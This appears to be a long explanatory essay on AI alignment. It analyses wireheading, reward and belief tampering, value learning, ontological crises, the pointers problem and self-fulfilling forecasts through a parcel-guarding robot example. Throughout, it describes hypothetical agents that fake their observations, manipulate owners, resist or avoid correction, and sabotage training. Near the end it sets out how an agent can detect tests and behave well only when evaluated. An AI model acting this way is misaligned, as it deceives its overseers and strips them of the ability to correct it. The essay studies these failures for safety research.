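With an honest reward of 0.9, the agent switches by the time it is 91% sure of the box, and with a reward of 0.5, by the time it is 67% sure. Exploring would normally make it more certain than that in either case.

A goal-seeking agent, which aims to receive a certain sequence of observations as soon as possible, has the box produce that sequence. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, has the box produce something monotonous. The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. It doesn't consistently use the box, because observations it wrote itself rule out very little. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but prove only some of them.

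They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But it would be bad at guarding the parcel, because its goal doesn't include where the parcel ends up, and it might well open the parcel to find out what is inside.

The reinforcement-learning agent can still be dangerous after it falsifies its reward, because the rest of its observations can stay accurate. In a simplified case where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, Ring and Orseau argue that the agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. A robot that had fixed its own reward at 1 would still have a reason to stop its owner from repairing it.

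Giving the reward program its own camera to make tampering harder can backfire. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent which shares its observations with the reward program loses information when it corrupts them, which gives it some reason not to. A robot whose reward program has a separate camera can tape over that camera's lens and still see where it is going.

### Scoring the future with the present goal

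Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed to remove the reward signal and build the utility function into the agent. His observation-utility agent applies this function to whole histories $h$, which contain everything the agent will have observed and done. *Embedded Agency* explains why this helps against wireheading. The agent evaluates each possible future with the utility function it has at present, and doesn't try to predict what its utility module will output once that future arrives. The two ways of scoring a plan are

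$$\mathbb{E}[\,U_{\text{later}}(h) \mid a\,] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\,U_{\text{now}}(h) \mid a\,]$$

Suppose the robot considers reprogramming the module so that an empty room counts as a success. The expression with $U_{\text{later}}$ gives this plan the highest possible score, but the one with $U_{\text{now}}$ scores it as low as any other plan in which the parcel disappears.

This protects the function but not its inputs. If $U_{\text{now}}$ just counts images of a parcel, the future with the photograph still scores 1.0 by the robot's current function. Since $h$ also includes the robot's actions, a designer could write a function that does not count images taken after a taping. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists for any task that a deterministic policy can reliably do, because the function can give reward for as long as the agent follows that policy. They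 admit that this has little practical use, because a designer who could write down the policy could install it directly.

Dewey's other design, the value learner, is for designers who don't know the right utility function. It has a pool of candidate functions and a rule $P(U \mid h)$ for how likely each is, given a history. It picks the action that maximises

$$V(a)=\sum_{h} P(h \mid a)\sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

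*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that could deliver a sandwich to its owner's workplace or her home. In the robot's case, suppose a thief has emptied the box and left the contents under the table, and the owner hasn't said which she wants. The robot can guard only one and thinks she is equally likely to want either. It would keep the box safe with probability 0.95, but the contents with probability only 0.6, because they fit in a pocket. If it asks her and guards the one she chooses, its probability of protecting what she wants is $0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.6=0.775$. If it guards the box without asking, the probability is $0.5\times0.95=0.475$, so the robot asks.

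The robot could also ask a leading question, to which its owner always answers "the box". If the rule for $P(U \mid h)$ counts this answer as ordinary evidence of what she wants, the plan scores 0.95 and the robot will manipulate her. A better rule would leave the odds even because her answer was certain in advance, so the plan would again score 0.475. Everitt and colleagues call learning "uninfluenceable" if its expected result is the same whatever the agent does. One way to achieve this is to give the agent a correct account of how the owner's answers depend on her wishes. The designer has to supply this account, since the agent never observes her wishes and can't check the account itself. Another way is to have the agent work out what she would have said if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to her and waiting. Neither method prevents an agent from seeking the information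 too eagerly, for example by interrogating her.

### Utility from the inferred state

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, deals with the photograph by changing what the utility function applies to. The agent first infers a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$. It then scores the hidden states $z$ that this model considers possible:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)$$

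For the parcel goal from the table, $u_q$ is 1 when the parcel is in the room and 0 otherwise, so $u(h)$ is the probability that the parcel is there, given everything the robot has seen and done. Taping the lens is part of $h$, so the model gives less weight to the images that follow.

In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a switch that is either on or off. The switch takes a new random setting every four time steps and otherwise doesn't change. The agent normally observes the switch, but it also has a delusion box, which lets it replace the observation with any value. At each step it predicts the next setting, and its utility is 1 if the prediction matches the actual switch and 0 otherwise. An agent that keeps observing the switch is right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so its average utility is $(3\times1+0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it feeds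 itself false observations, it has to guess at every step and its average falls to 0.5, so it doesn't use the delusion box. If utility had depended on the observation instead, the agent could have set every observation to match its prediction and scored 1.0.

The agent also has to learn that the switch is distinct from its observation, which it can do by experimenting with the box. If it falsifies the observation for a step or two and then stops, the old value normally returns, so something outside the observation must have stored it. Similarly, a robot could learn that a parcel still exists while its camera lens is covered by taping a photograph over the lens and then removing it.

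Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove anything about a broad class of agents. The agent keeps watching because it needs the information. In a deterministic environment that it already understood, it would have no reason either to keep the lens clear or to cover it.

A larger difficulty is that the designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function must start as a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", which the agent then has to match to some structure in whatever model it learns. It may find no match, or the wrong one. *The Pointers Problem* attributes a range of alignment failures to this difficulty, since the things people value are also latent variables in their own models.

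### Incentives in a causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues offer causal influence diagrams as a general method for finding incentives to tamper. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for what it maximises, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to a diamond.

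With $A$ for the robot's action and $L$ for the state of its lens, a reward that depends on the image gives two such paths:

$$A \rightarrow X \rightarrow I \rightarrow r, \qquad A \rightarrow L \rightarrow I \rightarrow r$$

The left-hand path runs through the parcel, as the designer intended, and the right-hand one is the photograph. If the diamond depends on $X$ instead, the lens can only affect it by way of the robot's own later action $A'$, which the image informs:

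$$A \rightarrow L \rightarrow I \dashrightarrow A' \rightarrow X' \rightarrow U$$

In such a case, the agent's only reason to affect the lens is to make the image more informative, so it might wipe the lens but wouldn't cover it.

The method can only rule incentives out. A path means that an incentive is possible, but whether there is one depends on the actual numbers. The conclusion also depends on the diagram being correct. If a visible camera deters thieves, the diagram needs an arrow from $L$ to $X$, and the robot has another reason to care about its lens.

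The same paper uses a small grid world to test what happens when an agent can change its own reward function. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward program starts out wrongly paying for rocks. The program gets corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain tiles. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents:

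- An ordinary reward maximiser sets the program to pay for both, then collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that scores plans with its present reward function, and foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, keeps away from the user and goes on delivering rocks.
- An agent that scores plans with its present reward function, but plans as though its later actions will follow that function whatever happens, has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles. It accepts the correction and delivers diamonds.

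An agent that uses its present goal to evaluate the future, and fully understands its situation, will therefore protect a mistaken goal as firmly as a correct one. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing between the two planning rules based on whether it matters more to protect the goal from accidents or to let the user change it.

They extend the analysis to the predictive model, where belief tampering arises. The reward depends on the agent's belief state, and different models can encode the same belief differently. One might store 90% confidence that the parcel is in the room as $(0.9, 0.1)$ and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$, so replacing the model could reverse what the reward function favours. They propose scoring future beliefs as the present model would compute them from future observations. The overwritten record then has no effect on the score. Given the evening's real images, the present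 model's expected result for that plan is 0.3, whatever the chip contains.

An agent that foresees how a new model would change its behaviour may now have a reason to preserve its present model, even against an engineer who wants to improve it. An agent that ignores such effects has no reason to influence its model. Both results assume that the reward function stays fixed and interprets the belief states correctly. If the reward function misinterprets some of them, the agent can gain by entering those states.

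The results also assume that the model is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. The thief who reads the robot's record over the network breaks this assumption. He leaves the parcel alone when the forecast is low, so the robot would save the parcel by overwriting its forecast with 0.1. A goal about the parcel therefore removes the reward only for belief tampering that doesn't protect the parcel. A designer who also wants an accurate record has to make that a separate requirement.

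### Does an agent know only its map?

Since about 2012, some contributors to LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and AI, have argued that none of these designs can work. They reason that the robot has no direct access to the parcel, so any quantity it maximises must be in its model, and the easiest way to raise that quantity is to edit the model. On this view, editing the model would satisfy any agent's goal, however its designer describes it.

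The robot has only its model to go by, but it judges a plan by its present prediction of where the parcel will be this evening, and planning to edit the record later doesn't improve that prediction. If the record is edited, the present model predicts that it will read "in the room" and that the parcel will be there with probability 0.3. The goal depends only on the parcel. The objection depends on confusing the model that evaluates the plan with the model that would exist after the plan was carried out.

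Hibbard uses his dogs as an example. He can't see them, but he judges from his mental model of the house that they are fairly happy. Because he wants them to be happy, he avoids anything that would mislead him about how they are.

An agent that can read its own code would still use its present utility function to choose among the functions it might install. This answers a more sophisticated version of the objection, in which the agent could compare those functions and choose the one that outputs the highest number. A high output from another function has no value under the present one. The objection would apply to an agent whose planner was built to maximise the output of whatever function is installed, but that agent is a reward maximiser.

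The reply applies only while the robot is choosing what to do. If a power surge later changes the record to "in the room", the robot will treat its goal as met even if the parcel is lost, and won't go to look for it. The robot can predict this, so it has a reason to protect the record beforehand, but it will have no reason to repair the record afterwards.

The reply also assumes that the agent's current model correctly represents what tampering does. A robot whose model has no variable for the lens would treat the photograph's image as proof of a parcel. It would then score the taping plan 1.0 on the parcel goal and tape up the photograph, even though its goal is the right one.

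Learning raises another difficulty, because the robot's model has to change as evidence comes in. Hibbard handles this by separating planning from learning. The agent evaluates plans with its current model and improves that model from its past observations and actions, so the planner does not choose what the model predicts. A real robot may not keep the two fully separate. If it selects which of today's images go into tonight's training, the planner has some control over the next model, and the engineer has to treat that selection as another action with consequences for the parcel.

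Hibbard gives a short proof that an agent maximizing its present utility function will never modify itself to follow a different policy. Suppose switching to a new policy would be strictly better by that function. Then the new policy would have to do better than the old one at some later step. But the old policy already chooses the best action at every step by the same function, so this is impossible. The proof assumes a constant discount rate for the future, an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement, and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program. The last assumption fails for a robot whose chip is part of its environment. The proof also assumes that the planner always finds the best option, which no real planner does.

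### Desires that a reward signal edits

All of this assumes that a designer writes down the utility function. Engineers who train an agent by reward don't write down its goal, and the AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes the kind of agent they may get in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. His agent plans with a learned world model and a learned estimate of how desirable things in that model are. It can't check a hypothetical plan against the true reward function, and learns what is rewarded only by receiving rewards.

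Byrnes pictures the training algorithm as a simple-minded demon that edits the agent's desires without understanding them or the world. When a reward is higher than the agent expected, the algorithm makes whatever the agent was thinking about at the time more desirable, and when the reward is lower, it makes it less desirable. The planner therefore pursues whatever the edits have made desirable, rather than generally trying to maximise reward. Its goal could be the parcel, the image, the reward signal itself or a mixture.

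The order in which an agent discovers what predicts its rewards matters, because once some desire predicts them accurately, no errors remain and the editing stops. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers". Suppose the robot first comes to value the parcel being on the table, and this predicts its rewards. If it later discovers that a number in its memory predicts them equally well, it learns a fact about itself but acquires no new desire. Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a wish for more reward other things being equal, from a strong one, which excludes every other wish. He expects that the weak kind is more likely.

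Suppose the robot in the parcel example has such a mixed goal, with weight $w$ on the image and $1-w$ on the parcel. Guarding scores 0.9 whatever $w$ is, and the photograph scores $0.3(1-w)+w$. The photograph scores higher only when $w$ is greater than $6/7$ (about 0.86). With equal weights, the robot still guards the parcel, even though part of its goal is about the image.

But the weights can change. If the reward program depends only on the image, and a picture falls in front of the lens while the parcel is out of the room, the robot receives a full reward that its desire for the parcel didn't predict. The algorithm attributes the reward to the image. Enough accidents like this, mixed with ordinary days, push $w$ towards 1, because the image predicts the reward every time and the parcel doesn't. The robot's desires drift even though it never chooses to change its goal and evaluates each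 plan by its present desires, as the reply to the LessWrong objection requires.

A robot that understood this process might try to stop it. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if his taste in ice cream changed, but would mind very much if something in his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. An agent that can foresee edits to its desires has, by default, a similar reason to sabotage the training algorithm. The sabotage would be welcome if the agent's desires were already right, but disastrous if its owner still needed to correct them.

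He would like engineers to find the concept of the reward signal in the agent's world model and fix its desirability at neutral. They could also find the concept of continued correction and make it highly desirable. Both measures work only if tools can locate a particular concept in a large, unlabelled network and that concept stays in the same place as the agent learns.

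## Why an agent that takes its predictions for the world is hard to align

An agent's concepts usually change as it learns. A better model may split an old concept in two, merge it with another or drop it, and a goal that used the old concept then refers to something else or to nothing. Every agent that learns has this problem, but it is worse for one that can't represent its old concept as a concept, because it can't work out what the concept was for.

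### The projective agent

A projective agent treats its predictions as the world and does not separately represent them as predictions that could be wrong. The name is a description rather than an established term and echoes Jaynes's mind projection fallacy. It is unrelated to the learning method in *Projective simulation for classical learning agents* (2013), where an agent projects itself into possible future situations based on its past experience.

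In the parcel example, a projective robot has a variable $X$ for the parcel's position but no variable $R$ for its own record of that position. It can still hold probabilities, plan well with them and have a goal about the parcel rather than the camera image. But it can't represent that "parcel" is a category its designers chose, or that its owner might think about the room in different categories. Real systems are probably only partly projective. For example, a robot might treat its camera as fallible but its floor plan as the building itself.

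Four arguments suggest that it is harder to align such an agent, meaning to give it the goal people intend and keep it pursuing that goal. Some also apply to other agents.

### A goal in terms that the model later drops

An agent's ontology is the set of states and things that its model allows for. Suppose a designer gives an agent the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and the agent's model defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) used this example to introduce the ontological crisis.

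A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over sensor readings, whose format stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the designer wants certain changes in the environment, and the readings are only a proxy for them. A designer could also forbid the agent to change its ontology, but the agent would then be much less capable. He therefore looks for a way to translate the goal.

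His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Let the subscript 0 stand for the old model and 1 for the new one. A translation $\phi$ assigns to each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average utility of the old states it translates to:

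$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\phi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s')$$

To choose $\phi$, de Blanc also introduces a translation in the opposite direction, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it needn't be an exact inverse. Each model should be able to simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A program searches for the pair of translations that minimises the total mismatch,

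$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, added up over the columns of the matrices.

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten runs of the program gave this translation:

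| New square | Old square it translates to | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent therefore goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The result is less obvious for other goals. If the designer had wanted the agent on the second square from the left, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new second square and about 0.5 to the third. Whether the third square should get about 0.5 depends on why the designer wanted the agent on the second, and neither model includes that reason.

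The method also can't recover distinctions that don't affect predictions. Suppose the robot's old model has one state for the owner's parcel being on the table and another for a perfect replica being there. The two look alike, respond alike to every action and never change into each other. Swapping them changes no prediction, so the program doesn't favor the correct translation over one that swaps them, though the difference would matter a great deal to the owner. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it can't handle large models or an agent whose sensors are replaced.

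One suggestion is to store more of the goal than a score for each state. *On Goal-Models* proposes that an agent should represent its goal as a model of how it wants the world to be, just as it has a model of how the world is. A commenter on the post argues that this would help in an ontological crisis, because such a model could contain the reasons for its parts. If the robot's goal included the fact that the owner means to give the contents to her sister on Friday, the robot would know that the goal applies to the contents when its model splits "the parcel" into box and contents. Nobody has yet turned this into a working method, and *On Goal-Models* describes the idea as inchoate.

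Only part of this problem comes from the agent being projective. A projective agent's goal is a function of $X$, and when $X$ disappears from its model, it has nothing else to consult. An agent that represents $X$ as an attempt to keep track of something can at least notice that its goal needs translating and ask for a translation, but second-order representation doesn't supply one. De Blanc's procedure would work even for a projective agent, because he imagines that the programmer, before switching the agent on, would translate the goal into every ontology it might adopt. The argument therefore shows that an agent needs some way to carry its goal across a change of model. The map-territory distinction helps mainly when the translation is bad and somebody has to notice.

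### When people's values refer to their own models

The owner has a model too, and her wishes refer to things in it. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that what people value is mostly a function of latent variables in their own models, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People want these things to actually be a certain way, not just to believe that they are. This creates a difficulty when something in a person's model doesn't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

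Wentworth asks which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means here. An AI that adopts the person's model will make bad predictions wherever that model is wrong. If the AI uses its own, better model, that model may not contain the variables the person cares about.

Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't help. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds, some with a genocide under way in a country the person seldom hears about. If the pictures don't show the genocide, the person ranks that world the same as a similar one without it. If they include a news report about it, the person ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It would then have learned to value the person's estimate of the outcome instead of the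 outcome itself, much as a robot might learn to value the camera image.

Behaviour also gives too little information about what people value. People care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, so no choice they make shows how much they care about them.

Wentworth regards the solution as a kind of translation between models. Demski partly disagrees in a follow-up also called *The Pointers Problem*. His example is depression, which people speak of as one hidden condition behind many symptoms. Many psychologists instead believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. An AI with this more detailed picture might have no single variable for depression. Its owner would still want to be rid of her depression, and the AI should not respond by convincing her that she is cured.

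Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and thinks an AI should be able to recognise when there isn't one. He suggests judging a translation by how strongly the person can expect, by her own standards of evidence, the AI's estimates of depression to correlate with the true values. She could trust those estimates more than her own, as she might trust an excellent psychiatrist's. If the AI instead aimed to agree with her estimates, it could succeed by misleading her.

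In a comment on Wentworth's post, Demski adds that an AI has to learn what people count as good evidence as well as what they value. If an AI believed that the moon was made of blue cheese, and its owner didn't trust that belief, the AI could have exactly her values and still make plans that she had good reason to reject. Other readers had objected to an earlier version of this idea because human beliefs are often irrational. Demski replies that the AI should use the standards people endorse on reflection, which may differ from the ones they follow. Much of the difficulty is then in working out what people would endorse on reflection. Someone who has based her whole morality on the happiness of her ancestors' ghosts may not know how she ought to react to learning that the ghosts don't exist, and may not trust her own first reaction.

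Even a robot that drew the map-territory distinction perfectly would face the pointers problem, because half of the problem lies in the owner's model. But a projective robot can't represent the problem. It has one set of variables, which it takes to be the contents of the room, so it must either interpret the owner's word "parcel" as one of them or treat the word as noise. A robot with second-order representations can have a variable for what the owner means by "parcel" and be uncertain how that relates to the box on the table.

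### Where a correction would go

Suppose the robot has been guarding the box, and the owner tells it, "You misunderstood. I wanted the contents." A projective robot with a fixed goal would change its predictions of what she will say and do next, but not its goal, because it has no variable for what she wanted that could differ from what its goal specifies.

As before, the robot can keep the box safe with probability 0.95 or the contents safe with probability 0.6, but not both. It predicts that if it lets her reprogram it, it will guard the contents and lose the box. Under its present goal, letting her reprogram it scores 0 and keeping her out of the room scores 0.95, so it treats her correction as something to prevent.

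A robot that follows Dewey's value-learning design treats what she says as evidence about what she wants. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for "she wants the box" and "she wants the contents", and that people misstate their wishes 2% of the time. After she says she wants the contents, the probability that she does rises to 0.98. Guarding the contents now scores $0.98\times0.6=0.588$, and guarding the box scores $0.02\times0.95=0.019$, so the robot switches to guarding the contents.

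*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the weighted sum such an agent maximises is itself a single, unchanging utility function of its history. The owner's correction takes effect through the rule $P(U\mid h)$, which connects what she says to what should count as success. Having more than one candidate goal is not enough. If the designer fixed the weights at one half each, whatever the history contained, the robot would have two candidate goals, but her correction would not change how it weighed them.

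The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because an agent may accept a correction that its world model doesn't represent. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) calls agents "ignorant" if they predict the future as though they could not change and judge it by their present utility function. An ignorant robot has no reason to stop its owner from altering its goal, so she can install a new one.

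An agent that predicts it will be corrected can be harder to correct. In the grid world of Everitt and colleagues, the agent that foresaw a correction stayed away from the user, while the one that planned as if nothing would change accepted it. The worrying case is an agent that can predict what its owner will do to it but cannot treat its goal as possibly mistaken. A simple projective robot may not yet be able to make that prediction. It gains the ability as its model of its owner improves, so tests on an early version may not reveal the problem.

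### Knowing about an error and planning with it anyway

An agent could know in detail how its model differs from the real world and still choose whatever scores best in the model. *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, a post about planners that search a learned model, makes this argument.

One example is the robot whose model treats every closed door as locked. According to the model, the parcel stays safe with probability 1 if the robot shuts the door and leaves to recharge, and with probability 0.9 if it stays on guard. In the real building, many closed doors are unlocked, so shutting the door and leaving keeps the parcel safe with probability only 0.6. The robot even has a record elsewhere in its memory that its model is wrong about doors. An engineer offers to repair the model. The robot correctly predicts that it would stay on guard after the repair, but it scores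 that future with the unrepaired model, which gives 0.9, compared with 1 for shutting the door and leaving. It therefore declines a repair that would have raised the parcel's real chance of staying safe from 0.6 to 0.9.

The post's own example suggests the opposite. Designers train an agent's model to predict a very bad ending whenever the agent seems to be deceiving people or secretly modifying itself. The prediction is false, and the model contains enough information about the agent's training to show this. But when the agent considers correcting the prediction, it foresees that it would then go on to deceive people or secretly modify itself. The uncorrected model predicts the bad ending for that future, so the agent leaves the false belief in place. The post includes a disclaimer that this isn't meant as an alignment strategy. That seems wise, since the scheme depends on a capable agent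 never acting on something it could know.

An agent could avoid this difficulty by planning with everything it knows. For an ideal Bayesian agent, learning that closed doors are often unlocked means changing its predictions about them, so the planner has no outdated prediction to use. The argument therefore applies to systems that keep knowledge about the model separate from the model the planner searches. Engineers build such systems. For example, a robot might have a language model that can discuss its faults and a motion planner that never receives the language model's output.

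Commenters on the post also object that most success in the real world comes from trial and error. One gives the example of corporations, which become very good at minimising their taxes without a perfect model of anything. Similarly, a robot that loses a few parcels behind unlocked doors will improve if its learning runs regardless of the planner's output. The objection is a good one when the losses are small and the robot detects them.

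### Predictions that also work as goals

So far the model has only made predictions, and the agent has scored them using a separate goal. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, removes this separation. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, a researcher who has compared the theory with language models, explains that the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and passes on only the errors. If someone predicts that she will be holding a cup of tea but isn't, she can remove the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup. According to active inference, the same equations describe both.

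In *Action Prevents Error*, Vance (2017) summarises the standard account, in which movement starts from predictions about the position of one's own body. Kulveit describes the step from goal to movement as conditioning on the future. For example, given that I will be holding the cup, I infer where my muscles are most likely to be now. He says the idea that the brain predicts sensory input is fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, but its extension to action has both strong proponents and doubters.

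The theory has attractions. *On Goal-Models* notes that if beliefs and goals are the same kind of model, we can talk about the distance between them and about moving towards a goal, which a bare utility function doesn't allow.

However, such an agent has to get its preferences from somewhere. Kulveit says that by default it would try to make its surroundings more predictable. The usual solution is a "fixed prior", a prediction that evidence doesn't change. Evolution may have fixed the prediction that one's body is at a healthy temperature. A person who is getting cold then can't remove the prediction error by expecting to be cold, so she has to warm herself up. Over time she learns to predict that she will be wearing a sweater when she goes out.

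A fixed prior on the parcel shows what can go wrong. Suppose that glare makes the table look empty in 1% of the images taken while the parcel is there, and that the robot now sees an empty table. If it started with an honest probability of 0.9 that the parcel is in the room, its new probability is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1}\approx0.08$$

If its designers instead gave the robot a prior of 0.999 so that it would work hard to keep the parcel there, the same image would lower its probability that the parcel is there only to about 0.91, and it would attribute the image to glare. With an ordinary prior, a second independent look would lower the probability to about 0.09. With a fixed prior, which the robot applies afresh at each look, the probability stays at about 0.91 however often it looks. The prior affects both how hard the robot works to keep the parcel there and how it interprets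 what it sees, and a value that suits the first purpose is wrong for the second.

A supporter of the theory could answer that when the prior is fixed, the error persists and drives the robot to act until the parcel is back. That works for body temperature, where the sensor is inside the body and hard to fool. But Filan points out that somebody who predicts that her visual field will contain a cup could remove the error by looking at a picture of one, which isn't how the theory is supposed to work. The robot could do the same with its photograph of the parcel. Suppose the three actions from the earlier example start out equally likely. If the robot conditions on this evening's image showing a parcel, taping up the photograph gets a probability of $1/(0.9+1+0.3)\approx0.45$, and guarding gets 0.41. If it conditions on the parcel itself, guarding gets 0.6 and the photograph 0.2. So even in active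 inference, the designer has to choose whether the robot conditions on the parcel or on the image.

Conditioning on success has another weakness, which a commenter on *On Goal-Models* describes in systems called decision transformers. These learn to predict how recorded games unfold. To make one play, an engineer tells it that the player will win and has it predict the player's next move. They work fairly well, but they don't reliably choose the move most likely to lead to a win, because their predictions also reflect what players usually do. Suppose a robot has spent 90% of its nights charging, when the parcel survives with probability 0.3, and 10% on guard, when it survives with probability 0.9. Given that the parcel survived, the robot was probably charging:

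$$P(\text{charging}\mid\text{parcel safe})=\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.9}=0.75$$

A robot that acts out its most probable route to success will leave the parcel and go to charge.

The post *separating prediction from goal seeking* recommends keeping the two apart, at least for people. It reports that people who are desperate for an outcome tend either not to imagine failure or to dismiss it as unlikely, so they are unprepared when it happens. The post describes its evidence as informal observation of people, which gives only weak support for claims about machines. But a planner that spent no computing time on futures without the parcel would be unprepared in the same way, and an engineer can check how a planner divides its time.

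### Forecasts that bring about what they forecast

A system that only forecasts can also make its predictions true if people act on them. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a prediction machine whose forecasts influence the events they predict. In the earlier example, the thief who read the robot's record made every confident forecast false, but with a different reader, more than one forecast can come true.

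Suppose the owner reads the robot's forecast each afternoon and hires a night guard only if the forecast gives the parcel at least an even chance of surviving, since she sees no point in paying to protect a parcel she expects to lose. The parcel survives with probability 0.9 with a guard and 0.01 without one. A forecast of either 0.9 or 0.01 would therefore be correct, and nothing about the parcel makes one more accurate than the other before the robot announces it.

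The two forecasts have different scores, however. When a forecast $p$ equals the true probability, its expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the optimistic forecast and about 0.01 for the pessimistic one. A robot that chose its forecast to minimise this error would announce 0.01, the owner would cancel the guard, and the parcel would almost certainly disappear, as predicted. The robot would choose this forecast because an almost certain loss is easier to predict than a probable success, not because it wants to lose the parcel.

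Whether a real forecaster would behave like this depends on how its designers train it. If training only moves each forecast towards what happened afterwards, a robot that starts above 0.5 will settle at 0.9, one that starts below will settle at 0.01, and neither will tend to switch. If the designers run many forecasters for a year and keep those with the lowest total error, they will select the pessimists. A planner that aims for accuracy and can predict the owner's reaction would find the pessimistic forecast without any selection. Scoring the robot only on forecasts that nobody has read removes the incentive in all these cases.

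### Language models

All four arguments apply best to an explicit planner, a system with an identifiable model, goal and search. De Blanc's corridor, the grid world of Everitt and colleagues and the robot with the closed doors all involve such planners, and we can calculate what each agent will do. In a language model, none of these parts is labelled, so applying each argument there requires other evidence.

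The pointers problem carries over to language models most easily, because it starts from the person's concepts. A chatbot that tries to help someone with depression has to deal with her concept of depression, whatever its own network contains. The argument about ontological crises is more speculative for language models. It assumes that an agent has a goal defined in one set of concepts and later switches to another set, whereas training shapes a language model's concepts and tendencies together. A crisis might occur when developers continue training a model that already has stable goals, but this is conjecture.

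A language model can clearly represent some corrections. "That isn't what I meant" is ordinary text, and human conversation gives the model many examples of people changing course in response. Developers can also correct the model from outside by changing its weights, which doesn't require the model to represent the correction. It would be harder to show that a model treats a correction as evidence about what the user wanted all along, rather than as a cue to apologize and try again. The worry about an agent that knows of an error and plans with it anyway applies to a chatbot whose caveats don't affect its plans.

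Kulveit argues that a language model in its initial training resembles an active inference system that receives inputs and never acts. After release, its outputs do change the world, since people post them online and act on them, but it lacks a fast loop from its actions back to its learning. A person who moves her hand sees the result at once, while the results of a language model's outputs might only appear months later, in the training data of a successor. Self-fulfilling prediction by language models is therefore still mostly conjecture, but it becomes less so as developers shorten the loop. The commenter who described decision transformers also thinks that language models easily misjudge what their own outputs cause, which would make deliberate manipulation of this kind harder and accidental manipulation more likely.

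### The case for leaving an agent confused

If distinguishing its model from the world makes an agent more capable, it may also make a badly aligned agent more dangerous. A robot that can't tell its model from the room will fail at many tasks, including harmful ones. It won't protect its memory chip from its owner if it doesn't know that the chip matters. It also may not realise that it is in a test.

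Suppose that a robot's goal is for the image to show a parcel, and that its designers rehearse it in a simulated room. Taping up the photograph gains the robot 1 unit in the real room. If it does so in a rehearsal, the designers notice and replace its goal, which costs it 9 units by its present goal. Let $t$ be the probability it assigns to being in a rehearsal. Taping pays only if

$$(1-t)\times1>9t,\quad\text{that is, if } t<0.1$$

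A fully projective robot has no variable for rehearsals. It tapes up the photograph the first time, and its designers catch it. A second robot knows that one session in five is a rehearsal but can't tell which, so it has $t=0.2$ and never tapes up the photograph. A third robot has noticed that simulated floors have no dust. On a dusty floor its $t$ falls to 0.02, so it behaves perfectly in every rehearsal and tapes up the photograph in the real room. All three robots have the same bad goal, but only the third, which best distinguishes the simulation from the world, causes a real loss.

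Some evidence suggests that language models can do part of this. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports that Gemini, Google's language model, avoids misbehaving when it interprets a scenario as a trap. However, it still behaved unethically in about 25% of the cases where it took itself to be under evaluation, which the post doesn't explain. And if a model behaves better because it suspects a trap, the test results are misleading about how it behaves otherwise.

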